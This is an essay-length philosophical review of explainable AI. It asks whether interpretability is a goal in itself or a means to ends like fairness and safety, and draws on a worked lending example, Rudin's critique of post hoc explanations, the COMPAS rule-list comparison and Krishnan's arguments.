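# Is interpretability an end, or are interpretability and explanation methods both tools?

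## What explanation methods are and what they might be for

Explanation methods are algorithms that take a machine-learning model, or a model and one of its outputs, and return an account of why the model behaves as it does. This explanation may be a list of numbers, a rule, a sentence or a diagram of part of the model. The research field that develops these methods is called explainable artificial intelligence (XAI). Researchers in the field often use the word interpretability, which in its plainest sense means how well a given person can understand a model or its outputs.

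A natural view is that explanation methods are tools for achieving interpretability. Honegger (2018) takes this view in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, a thesis with a section titled "Explanations as Tools to Establish Interpretability". Other writers think people want to understand a model only to achieve something further, such as safety or fair treatment, which would make interpretability a tool too. Others hold that an institution can owe people an explanation of what it does to them, regardless of the consequences.

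### Trained models and opacity

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as a fixed function $f_\theta$ that turns an input $x$ into a prediction $f_\theta(x)$. The parameters $\theta$ are the adjustable numbers inside the function. Training sets them, usually by changing them step by step until the predictions fit past examples. Newton's law of gravitation is also a model under this definition, and a neural network differs from it mainly in size.

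Boge points out in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems* that anyone with enough time can usually look up a model's algorithm and overall form, unless the code is proprietary. But people don't grasp how a very large number of parameters jointly produce a particular output. Boge adopts the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know every element of it that matters for knowledge. Opacity is therefore relative to a person, and a model that its developer can follow may be opaque to everyone else.

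Some models are interpretable by design. For example, the builder may limit a model to a short list of rules or a weighted sum of a few inputs. But these forms don't guarantee that a model is easy to understand. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues that a linear model with very many inputs, or a deep decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. When a model wasn't built to be understood, people usually rely on post hoc explanations, which a method produces after training.

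### A lender's model

Suppose a lender trains a small neural network on its past loans. The network takes two yes/no features, whether an applicant has a steady income and whether they have a clean repayment record, and returns a score from 0 to 100. The lender grants the loan if the score is at least 60.

| Steady income | Clean repayment record | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 20 | Refusal |
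| Yes | No | 40 | Refusal |
| No | Yes | 50 | Refusal |
| Yes | Yes | 90 | Loan |

Four people deal with this model. The applicant, whom the literature calls the decision subject, has a steady income and a missed payment on file, scores 40, and is refused. The loan officer passes on the decision and can overrule it. The developer maintains the network, and the regulator checks whether the lender treats its applicants lawfully. The model has only two features, so its entire behaviour fits in a table of four rows, and a reader can check any explanation against it. A realistic credit model has far too many combinations of inputs to list this way. Even the small table doesn't show how the network computes the score from the inputs.

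### The main kinds of explanation method

Feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its share in an output. If an applicant with a good income and a good record scores 70 points more than one with neither, an attribution method has to divide those 70 points between the two features. SHAP, a widely used method, relies on the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added. If income is added first, it contributes 20 points and the record then contributes 50. If the record is added first, it contributes 30 and income then contributes 40. Income therefore gets (20 + 40)/2 = 30 points and the record gets (50 + 30)/2 = 40.

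A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output. The applicant would be told that with a clean repayment record, their score would have been 90 and they would have received the loan. Producing such an explanation requires only the ability to try inputs and see their scores.

A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the complicated one, either everywhere or, as with the method LIME, only near one prediction. Among surrogates that only add up points, the best one for the lender's network starts at 15 and adds 30 for income and 40 for the record, giving scores of 15, 45, 55 and 85. All four decisions are right, but each score is off by five points because a plain sum cannot represent that the two features are worth more together than apart. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how well an explanation matches what the model computes. This surrogate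 is faithful to the decisions but not quite faithful to the scores.

Probes and circuits concern the inside of a network. A probe is a small additional model trained to read a piece of information from the network's activations, the numbers that its layers pass on. A developer might use one to find out whether a middle layer still carries the applicant's income status. A circuit is a group of connected components that together perform one computation, such as adding the extra points when both features are present. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to work out such internal mechanisms.

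Language models can also write plain-language explanations of their own outputs or those of another model. Lipton described an early system in which one model chose actions in a game and a second explained them in words. The second model had learned to reproduce explanations that human players gave, so its explanations could sound right and still misdescribe what the first model had done.

### From method to further aim

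A method returns an explanation, which may help a person understand the model better, and that understanding may help them achieve some further aim. Someone who understands the model in this sense can, for instance, predict its outputs or say what would change them. In the lender's case, the method returns the sentence about the repayment record. The applicant learns the reason for the refusal, checks the file, finds that the missed payment belongs to someone else, and appeals. But the sentence may be unfaithful to the model, or the applicant may misread it. Even an applicant who understands everything may find that the file is correct and there is nothing to appeal.

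To ask whether interpretability is the end is to ask three questions about this chain, and they can have different answers.

Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020), thinks explanation methods exist to produce understanding. He describes understanding as the mental state that researchers in the field are aiming at, and urges them to study it instead of searching blindly for explanatory devices. Some uses don't fit this view well. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, mentions that the same methods are used during training to select features. A developer's script could drop every feature with a low attribution score, and the model might improve without anyone understanding it better.

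Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, separates final goods from instrumental goods. In her wording, as quoted by Langton (2007), people value final goods for their own sake and instrumental goods for the sake of something else. The borrowed money has instrumental value to the applicant because of what it will buy. Understanding the refusal has instrumental value if it leads to a successful appeal, but there is dispute over whether that understanding also has final value.

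Something can have final value because of its relation to other things. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, discuss a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. Admirers may value it for its own sake, with no use for it in mind, because it was hers. Similarly, someone could hold that the applicant's understanding matters for its own sake because the decision concerns the applicant's own life, while a stranger's understanding of the same four-row table matters very little. The two philosophers also warn that the phrase "value as an end" can mislead. The warning applies here because engineers may make understanding the end of a year's project, in the sense of what they are trying to produce, without supposing that it has final value.

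A lender might owe an applicant an explanation even if it would have no consequences, much as a borrower owes a repayment whether or not the money does the lender any good. The file might be accurate, with no appeal possible and no chance that the applicant will ever apply for credit again. To say that the lender must still explain itself is to make a claim about right conduct, which Korsgaard treats as a separate category from the goodness of things.

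### Words without a settled meaning

The question is hard to answer partly because researchers have used "interpretability" to mean several things. In the literature Lipton examined in 2016, researchers wanted it as a basis for trust, a source of hypotheses about causes, a check on whether a model would hold up in new conditions, information for human decision-makers, and a safeguard of fairness. They disagreed just as much about what makes a model interpretable. For some it was transparency, meaning that a person can follow how the model works. For others it was the availability of post hoc explanations, which may not show how the model works. Lipton concluded that the term had no agreed meaning, but he did find a common motive. People ask for interpretability when accuracy on test data fails to capture everything they care about when the model is in use.

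One of his examples is credit scoring. The American company FICO trained its credit models with logistic regression, a simple weighted sum passed through a curve, and cited interpretability as a reason. Borrowers can improve one of the inputs, their debt ratio, by requesting higher credit limits while spending as before. This raises their scores without changing their ability to repay. So an explanation that helps applicants raise their scores may make the lender's predictions less accurate, and a paper that promises "interpretability" to both leaves out this possible conflict.

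The related term "explainability" adds to the confusion. Gambhir and colleagues use interpretability for a person's ability to understand a model's inner workings, and explainability for the ability to connect those workings to knowledge of the subject, in their case physics. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US standards institute, nearly reverses these definitions. It uses explainability for the mechanisms of a system and interpretability for the meaning of its output in light of the system's purpose. For Leblanc, a model is interpretable if a person can understand it just by considering the model itself, while explainability refers to methods that reveal information hidden in the model. He thinks the two work best together.

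Many people in the field do not distinguish interpretability from explainability. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that 7 of 15 interviewees from industry and universities treated the words as interchangeable. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds the terminology inconsistent and traces many of the differences to disciplinary habits. Lipton's advice to define interpretability before making claims about it remains sound, and following it matters more than which definition people choose.

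### Saying what an explanation is for

Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposes replacing the general question with four specific ones: what needs explaining (the topic), to whom (the stakeholder), how (the instrument), and why (the goal). The topic and stakeholder together determine what he calls an epistemic end, an end concerning what somebody believes or understands. He then applies a principle of instrumental rationality, which says that given an end, one ought to adopt certain means if and only if they further it. It follows that no method is good or bad in general, and that a regulator who demands "transparency" from the lender without naming a topic or a recipient gives the developer no basis for choosing a method. Buchholz makes this complaint about the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the draft of its AI Act.

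For the applicant, the topic is the refusal. A circuit diagram would be useless to someone without training in machine learning. A counterfactual looks much better, but its suitability also depends on the goal. If the applicant wants to contest the decision, the sentence about the repayment record shows where to look. If the applicant wants to succeed next year, the same sentence may be poor advice, because it describes how the model responds to a changed input but not how causes work in the world. For example, taking out small loans and repaying them to build a clean record might strain the income that the model also counts. Buchholz concludes that counterfactuals are a suitable means of contesting a decision but not of reversing it later.

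Buchholz allows for longer sequences, which he calls cascades, where each end is the means to the next. One chooses a method by reasoning backwards from the final goal. Cascades can include the goals that, according to Krishnan, the word "interpretability" only hides. Buchholz still insists that every cascade has at its core a link between an explanation and somebody's state of mind. That seems right for explanations that someone reads, but it is less clear for the developer's script, which acts on attribution scores that nobody looks at.

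Boge objects that naming a topic and a stakeholder does not explain why anyone wants the explanation. This objection applies to the shorter version of Buchholz's formula but not to the longer one, which includes the goal. Boge adds a view about what that goal is. He borrows a distinction from biology, where a cold front may be the proximate cause of a warbler's leaving on a particular day in August, while the scarcity of food in winter is an ultimate cause. He argues that the proximate aim of an explanation method is always roughly to explain some aspect of a model to the people concerned. The ultimate aim varies, more with the setting than with the individual. In medical practice it is to save lives or to get patients to accept the most reliable treatment, and in law it is to settle who is responsible.

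For the loan, the proximate aim is to make the reasons for the score of 40 clear. If the case resembles Boge's legal example of an automated hiring system, the ultimate aim is to make somebody answerable for the refusal. A loan officer who had a suitable explanation and let the decision stand can no longer blame the software. Lending also shows where the proposal is weakest, because the applicant and the lender want different things from the same setting.

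Science is the exception in Boge's account because its ultimate aim is itself a kind of understanding. For example, an economist might seek an explanation of the lender's network as a step toward understanding why people default on loans.

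## The view that understanding the model is the aim

On one view, an explanation method succeeds only if someone ends up understanding the model. By this standard, a developer who runs an attribution method on the refused application and files the numbers where nobody reads them has produced an explanation but achieved nothing, even if the numbers are faithful to the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. In one test they propose, people use an explanation and an input to predict the model's output.

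Someone can hold this view without thinking that understanding is valuable for its own sake. Most of its defenders want people to understand models for the sake of safety, fairness or knowledge. They think developers often can't aim at these goals directly and so should aim at understanding.

### Aims that nobody can write down in full

Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument has five steps:

1. People want more from a system than accurate predictions. They may also want it to be safe or to avoid discrimination.
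2. Nobody can state some of these criteria completely. For example, nobody can list every test that a partly self-driving car should pass, or every hidden factor that could make a credit score discriminatory.
3. If nobody has fully stated a criterion, a developer can't train a model to meet it or test whether the model does.
4. A person who understands how the system reaches its outputs can compare that reasoning with what they care about, and may notice a problem for which no one wrote a test.
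5. So people need to understand the model when the statement of the problem is incomplete.

Many systems therefore need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Either errors in these systems do little harm, or long study and use have given people enough reason to trust them.

They also distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is and reason with the result. They can't do this for an incomplete problem, because nobody has worked out what to measure.

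The lender has aims of both kinds:

| What the lender wants | Can it state this in full? | How it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate predictions of repayment | Yes | Compare predictions with the outcomes of past loans |
| A clean record never lowers the score | Yes | Read the four rows of the model's table |
| Equal approval rates for two named groups | Yes | Count the approvals in each group |
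| No unfair treatment of any applicant | No | Look at how the model uses its inputs and judge |
| Loans that leave borrowers better off | No | Ask what repayment, the thing the model predicts, leaves out |

The lender can't be certain whether a particular applicant would repay, but it can estimate the default rate among similar borrowers, with a margin of error. Fairness is harder to assess. Suppose the loan officer reads the model's table and sees that a missed payment takes 50 points off the score of an applicant with a steady income. The officer asks what counts as a missed payment and learns that a bill overlooked during a hospital stay counts the same as a deliberate default. The lender had no test for this because nobody had thought of it. But the officer also needed to know how the lender fills in its records, and couldn't have learned that from the model alone.

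The fourth step is the weakest. An outside audit or complaints from applicants might expose the same problem, and a person who understands the model may overlook the same things as whoever specified it. Doshi-Velez and Kim call explanations only one way to make such gaps visible. Their argument gives a good reason to seek understanding where specifications are incomplete, but it doesn't show that understanding is necessary.

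One could also try to complete the specification. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) proposes translating what stakeholders want to know into formal requirements, such as finding the smallest intervention that would change a decision. It concedes that nobody can readily prove formally that such a requirement captures what the stakeholders meant, and recommends seeking agreement across several disciplines. So people still have to judge whether something is missing, but in the requirement instead of the model.

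### Explanations that nobody understands

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science each apply to neural networks as they would to anything else. They therefore disagree with the common view that a neural network is a black box because its outputs have no explanation. On the oldest of the four accounts, explaining an event means deducing it from law-like statements together with particular facts.

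One example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four classes of breast density. In clinical use, it agreed with expert assessments 90% of the time. A complete explanation of one of its classifications lists every weight and connection, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network outputs the most probable class. The classification can be deduced from this list, but no radiologist could understand the explanation.

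Erasmus and colleagues conclude that complexity never makes an output less explainable, because a longer deduction is still a deduction. Greater complexity can make the output harder to understand, because understanding also depends on the person. In their view, any trade-off is between accuracy and understanding rather than accuracy and explainability.

They define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. An interpretation may cover fewer cases, approximate the original with something simpler, or put it in a more familiar but equivalent form. In the lender's case, the full list of weights with the arithmetic is the explanation of the score of 40. The sentence about the repayment record is an interpretation of that list for one applicant.

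For Erasmus and colleagues, a model has an explanation from the start, and interpretation is work that someone does on that explanation. In the usual account, a method supplies the explanation, which then makes the model interpretable. LIME and SHAP, which most researchers call explanation methods, are interpretation methods in Erasmus and colleagues' vocabulary. If they are right, producing an explanation can hardly be the goal, since anyone with access to the network already has one.

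Some philosophers would deny that a list of weights explains anything, because they think a good explanation has to suit its audience. Erasmus and colleagues accept that their account allows many unsatisfying explanations, but reply that people can explain things they don't yet understand, and often do so while learning. The dispute matters little to the applicant, who can't use a printout of weights on either account.

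### Rudin's case against post hoc explanation

Erasmus and colleagues hope to keep complex networks and interpret them, but the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would replace such networks wherever the stakes are high. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, treats an explanation as a second model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation would equal the original and make it unnecessary, so an explanation used alongside a black box must be wrong somewhere.

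The surrogate for the lender's network is off by five points on every score. The developer could fix this by having the surrogate start at 20, add 20 for income and 30 for the record, and add another 20 for applicants with both. All four scores would then be right, but the lender could use this sum instead of the network.

The argument works for surrogates of the whole model, but less well for explanations that claim less. "With a clean record you would have scored 90" is true of the network but could not replace it. Rudin objects that such explanations leave out too much. A refused borrower might qualify by saving more or by finding a better-paid job, and the lender doesn't know which would be easier for that person. Similarly, a map of the parts of an image that a network relies on can look much the same for the label "Siberian husky" as for the label "flute". Her statement that explanations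 "must be wrong" is therefore too strong, but it is fair to say that they must be wrong or incomplete.

A surrogate can also match a model's outputs while using different features. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the American data Rudin has studied, so a surrogate that uses race could closely imitate a model that doesn't. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica overlooked this when it accused COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, of depending on race.

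Rudin concludes that for high-stakes decisions, developers should use models that are interpretable by design, since such a model is its own explanation. She suggests a rule against deploying a black box for certain decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Under a weaker rule, organisations that introduce black boxes would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are.

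### COMPAS and a short rule list

Her best-known example compares COMPAS, which American courts use in bail and parole decisions, with a list of three rules. The data come from *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), which Rudin wrote with Elaine Angelino and others. They used records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014. The task was to predict who would face a new criminal charge within two years.

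Their algorithm, CORELS, searches for the rule list with the best balance between few errors and few rules. A typical result predicts a new charge for three groups:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

It predicts no new charge for everyone else. The researchers split the records into ten parts and tested each list on the part it hadn't learned from. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, with a standard deviation of 1.9, when the researchers counted medium and high scores as predictions of a new charge.

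Both results are modest. About 46% of the people faced a new charge, so predicting no new charge for anyone would have been right about 54% of the time. The rule lists also had the advantage of learning from the same county's records, while experts designed COMPAS by hand.

The comparison is weaker evidence about complexity than it may seem. Rudin notes that COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, and that it would probably count as interpretable if the company published it. Better evidence comes from the same experiment, where random forests, which combine many decision trees, and support vector machines showed no statistically significant advantage over the rule lists.

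Simplicity didn't remove the racial disparity either. The rule lists and COMPAS both wrongly flagged black defendants much more often than white ones. The researchers claim only that people can debate a model's fairness more easily when they can see the model, not that their lists are fair. COMPAS also requires more than 130 pieces of information. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

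### Whether simple models cost accuracy

Rudin's proposal would be expensive if interpretable models predicted much worse than black boxes. She calls it a myth that they necessarily do, especially for tables of meaningful features such as income and payment history. Lending is one of her best cases. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, report results on loan data from FICO with 23 features:

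| Model | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive risk model (interpretable) | 73.8% |

The results varied by about two percentage points between test sets, so the ranking means little. A single decision tree with seven leaves also reached about 72%. FICO had released the data for a competition to explain black boxes, and the organisers hadn't expected an interpretable model to match them.

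Rudin and colleagues offer the Rashomon effect as the explanation. Many datasets allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy. The statistician Leo Breiman named this effect after a film in which four people describe the same killing differently. The Rashomon set contains all the models of a given class that perform about as well as the best one.

Their argument assumes that every complicated model has a simple model within some small distance $\delta$ of it, where distance measures how much two models differ as functions. If $k$ balls of radius $\delta$ fit inside the Rashomon set without overlapping, each ball contains a simple model, so the set contains at least $k$ simple models that are also accurate. A larger set has room for more balls. It is plausible that a shallow decision tree can closely approximate a deep one, but much less plausible that a short rule list can closely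 approximate a network that classifies photographs.

Noise in the outcomes helps make these sets large. Whether a borrower repays depends partly on luck, such as whether they fall ill next year. A complicated model tends to fit chance patterns in its training data and so does worse on new borrowers. The developer notices this and switches to a simpler class of models, in which a larger share of the models are about equally good.

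In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) sees no general trade-off between accuracy and simplicity for noisy problems, provided that "simple" includes well-optimised trees and additive models. Image recognition has less noise, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair, and she grants that very complex networks dominate in vision and language.

The same reasoning supports her case against surrogates. A trained network always gives the same score for the same input, so its outputs contain no noise. Rudin and colleagues accept that imitating a fixed model with a simpler one generally reduces accuracy, even where a simple model could predict repayment directly just as well. Erasmus and colleagues describe the same difficulty with decision trees, which tend to become very large when they imitate useful networks.

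Black-box models sometimes outperform interpretable ones on tabular data too. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets using macro F1, a score between 0 and 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. On one dataset, XGBoost, a black-box method built from many trees, scores 0.716 and logistic regression scores 0.701. On another, XGBoost scores 0.638, decision trees 0.448 and logistic regression 0.224. Rudin could reply that decision trees and logistic regression are weak examples of interpretable models. The paper also introduces an interpretable neural network, which scores 0.634 on the second dataset but trails XGBoost by 0.878 to 0.942 on a third.

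A good simple model may also be hard to find. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) notes that algorithms for listing an entire Rashomon set exist only for fairly simple classes of model, and that those for rule-based models tend to scale poorly. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. They found no stable ranking for classification tasks such as loan approval, so a lender might have to try several methods. Those that search for very compact models took much longer to train. The study compares interpretable methods only with one another, so it can't show how much accuracy a lender would lose by avoiding black boxes.

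Sometimes interpretability improves accuracy. Rudin's team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from messy records, some dating from the nineteenth century. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. But power engineers could read the simpler models, and their comments helped the team correct the data and refine the problem, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. This also illustrates Doshi-Velez and Kim's fourth step, since the engineers noticed mistakes that had not shown up in any accuracy score.

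Rudin concedes most about language, where *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) now offers a partial reply. The paper introduces Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. Before producing each word, the model passes its internal state through a layer of human-readable concepts, drawn from a library of more than 33,000. The contributions of the concepts and of an unlabelled remainder add up exactly to the model's output scores. Its average benchmark result is within about 10% of those of similar models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. But a large and much less readable network still computes which concepts are active, so the exact account covers only the last step.

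### Simple models that people misread

A simple model that shows exactly how it makes its predictions can still mislead its readers. The rule that predicts arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences sounds close to certain, but the rule lists that contain it are wrong about a third of the time. A judge might also conclude from such a list that youth causes crime. Rudin warns against this kind of inference, because a variable can help predict an outcome without causing it.

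The FICO models show that someone can understand a model without learning why people default. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much worse each model became. Scrambling the share of available revolving credit that borrowers were using raised the error measure of logistic regression by 23%, but made no measurable difference to the additive model, which was just as accurate. Someone who studied only one of these models might decide that credit use drives default or that it doesn't matter, depending on which model they studied.

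It is also unclear how much simple forms help people understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim complain that researchers often declare a class of models interpretable because it looks that way to them. Erasmus and colleagues note that little evidence supports the common preference for decision trees and linear models, though they cite some studies in which people coped well with short rule lists. Billa and colleagues measure interpretability by structural features such as tree size, without testing people. According to *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), what formally makes a model interpretable to a given person remains an open question.

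Rudin agrees that no single definition of interpretability suits every field. She and her colleagues reply that "understandable models have understandable flaws", which users can see and ask to have fixed. Where many models are equally accurate, users can also choose the one that makes most sense to them. This reply has some force, because a judge who misreads a rule list can go back to it and find the mistake, while one who relies on an unfaithful explanation of a secret model has nothing to check it against. But being able to check a model is different from understanding it. If an explanation method succeeds only when someone understands, a model that serves as its own explanation has to meet the same standard. Its developer can find out whether it does only by testing it with the people who will use it.

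## The view that understanding is only a means

If people want to understand a model only for the sake of safety, fairness or better decisions, they might do better to pursue those aims directly. Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that researchers have treated interpretability, which is one possible solution, as the problem itself and so have overlooked other solutions. She recommends that they talk about those aims rather than interpretability wherever they can.

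Krishnan's argument has to show more than that understanding is a means to other ends. As Buchholz notes, a single end can have several possible means. A bus may get someone to the station just as well as a taxi, but nothing can replace food as a means of staying alive. Krishnan's recommendation is a good one only if other means can serve the same ends as understanding.

### What "interpretable" means for an algorithm

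Krishnan first argues that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. Defining an interpretable algorithm as one that people can understand only moves the difficulty to the word "understand". Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, lists three things a person might have to understand: the prediction, the inner workings that produced it, or the justification for it. A developer who claims to have made the lender's network interpretable could mean any of these. Until someone settles which meaning applies, nobody can judge whether a technical property, such as having few parameters, is a good formal definition.

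An account of a model's inner workings may also fail to justify its output. Pedeferri quotes Krishnan's comparison with a person who is asked for the reasons behind an answer and describes how their neurons are firing. The lender could have a causal account of the score of 40 without a justification for it, or the reverse. The causal account would list the activations that the application caused, and the justification would explain why one missed payment is a good reason to expect another.

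This argument is weaker than it seems, because a researcher can stipulate a meaning, such as success on Doshi-Velez and Kim's prediction test. But someone can still ask why it matters whether people can predict the outputs, and the answer will probably mention a further aim. Krishnan's case therefore depends mainly on her second argument, which concerns those aims. She acknowledges that she hasn't made "a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

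### The ends that Krishnan names

Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, replies to each of Krishnan's ends. One is justification. A loan officer needs some reason to believe that an applicant who scores 40 is a bad risk, and understanding the network is one way to get it. Krishnan points to another, based on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. If the network's scores have predicted repayment well for years, the officer can reasonably believe them without knowing how the network computes them. Durán (2023), in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, defends a version of this theory in which the signs of reliability lie outside the algorithm.

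Buijsman accepts that this may justify trust in the network generally, but points out that the officer must also decide about individual cases. Suppose a larger version of the network scores an applicant with a very high income and no credit history. Krishnan could recommend outlier detection, which flags cases unlike those in the training data. The officer would then know to be careful with this application, but not whether the network had handled it sensibly. The network might treat an empty history as neutral or as a long series of missed payments. Buijsman thinks more insight into the processing might show which it does, though he leaves open whether people catch more mistakes this way.

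Krishnan's argument is stronger when the goal is to detect discrimination. The lender can compare approval rates between groups, run the network on invented applicants who differ only in the relevant respect, and look for bias in the records used to train it, all without following the network's calculations. Krishnan calls interpretability "one tool among many" against discrimination. Buijsman thinks that is fair, but adds that such measures may not catch every problem and that transparency might make the search more effective. For instance, a comparison of men and women wouldn't reveal the unfair treatment of hospital patients in the lender's records. Still, understanding does seem replaceable for discrimination that somebody already knows how to measure.

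The next end Krishnan considers is combining a model's output with other evidence. She thinks this requires knowing only which indicators each source relies on. Suppose half of all applicants would repay, and the network and the loan officer are each right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they are right in about 94% of the cases where both predict repayment, because (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.94. If the officer uses the same two features in the same way as the network, their agreement adds no evidence of repayment and the figure stays at 80%. Krishnan allows that their agreement can still show that the officer is handling the data sensibly.

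This works less well when the officer and the network disagree. If both used the same missed payment to reach opposite conclusions, a list of indicators can't show which one made the mistake. Buijsman observes that people settle such disputes by asking each other for reasons. Even agreement can mislead, since the officer and the network may share a bias.

Krishnan mentions two more ends for which interpretability might be needed, finding causal explanations in science and winning the public's trust, and names no substitute for it in either case. The public may refuse to accept opaque models even if it would be justified in believing their outputs, partly because experts keep insisting on explainability. That need could disappear if the experts changed their minds. The scientific need would probably remain, because a scientist who wants to learn from a model what causes a disease needs more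 than correct predictions.

How much Krishnan's substitutes replace also depends on what counts as understanding. She suggests testing a classifier to see which features it tracks, without examining the steps it performs. Someone who does this with the lender's network will learn how a clean record affects the score and can then predict the network's outputs, which is one way of understanding it. Krishnan has therefore shown only that knowledge of the internal steps is replaceable here. *EIS II*, a post by an AI safety researcher, cites her in favour of a broad use of "interpretability" that would cover any insight that helps people learn or do what they want with a model.

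### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors often rely on treatments they can't explain, as the philosopher Alex John London points out in a 2019 article, *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, which Buijsman quotes at length. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. They were right to use these drugs because they had evidence that they helped. London also describes treatments that doctors adopted because a theory recommended them, but that harmed patients. He concludes that where people know little about the underlying causes, they should choose the more accurate model over the more explainable one. A less accurate model would miss more diseases and send more healthy patients for needless tests.

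Buijsman replies that an algorithm that helps diagnose patients differs from a drug. A doctor who can't explain how lithium works can still explain the decision to prescribe it by citing trials and the patient's symptoms. Other doctors can examine those reasons and disagree with them. An opaque model that recommends lithium gives them no comparable reasons to examine.

This reply seems only partly convincing to me, since a doctor could also point out that a model has been right in nine out of ten similar cases. Buijsman concedes that people may trust their doctors for much the same reason.

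Buijsman's later article, *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026), makes a stronger case. He accepts for the sake of argument that only outcomes matter, and points out that a model's accuracy is not an outcome. Doctors and loan officers make the final decisions, and they may ignore a model's good advice or follow its bad advice, so London's own standard requires more than a test of the model. A trial comparable to a drug trial would measure what happens to patients whose doctors use the model. If those patients did better, the hospital would have a good reason to adopt the model whether or not anyone understood it. London does show that evidence of outcomes can replace understanding in that choice, but he doesn't show that a doctor can do without understanding when the model seems to be wrong about a particular patient.

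Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma go further and doubt that explanation methods could ever make a black box transparent. To believe a heatmap of the parts of an image that influenced a model, one would need a reason to trust the method that produced it, then a reason to trust that reason, and so on. Buijsman answers that some explanations need no further method to support them. The lender can check the counterfactual about the repayment record by entering a clean record and reading the score. This stops the regress, although it confirms only one fact about the network.

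### The charge of a double standard

Humans don't explain their own decisions very well either. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli and colleagues worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are.

*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes an experiment by Petter Johansson and others in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then secretly swapped the pictures and asked the participants to justify their choice. Most didn't notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. The philosopher Cameron Buckner concludes that an unbiased assessment would rate humans about as opaque as deep neural networks. If an applicant has to accept a loan officer's after-the-fact reasons, the argument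 goes, similar reasons from a machine should be good enough.

Peters replies that people often make their reasons true after stating them. An officer who tells an applicant "I refused you because of the missed payment" may have been moved by something else, perhaps the applicant's manner. But after saying this, the officer is under some pressure to refuse the next applicant with a missed payment, and to approve one with a clean record whose manner is just as bad. So the stated reason helps others predict what the officer will do. When LIME produces a similar sentence about a network, the network doesn't change to match it, so someone who reads the sentence as they would a colleague's explanation may expect the network to be more consistent with it than it is.

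In this reply, Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent, and compares a single person with a single system. Jocelyn Maclure, whom Peters also discusses, looks instead at institutions such as courts, which have rules and checks that can correct for an individual's poor self-knowledge. A lender could perhaps add such checks to its network by publishing the reasons it accepts and having staff overturn scores that conflict with them, but the commitment would then be the lender's rather than the network's.

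Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, reject the comparison because the fact that people often justify themselves without giving their actual reasons is no argument for building machines that do the same. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, likewise argue that algorithms should be held to a higher standard in some situations.

Even if the charge of a double standard is right, it doesn't show that understanding is replaceable. Zerilli and colleagues still call explainability important, and their argument is about how much explanation people can reasonably demand. One could equally respond to the face experiment by demanding more explanation from humans.

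### Outputs that people can check

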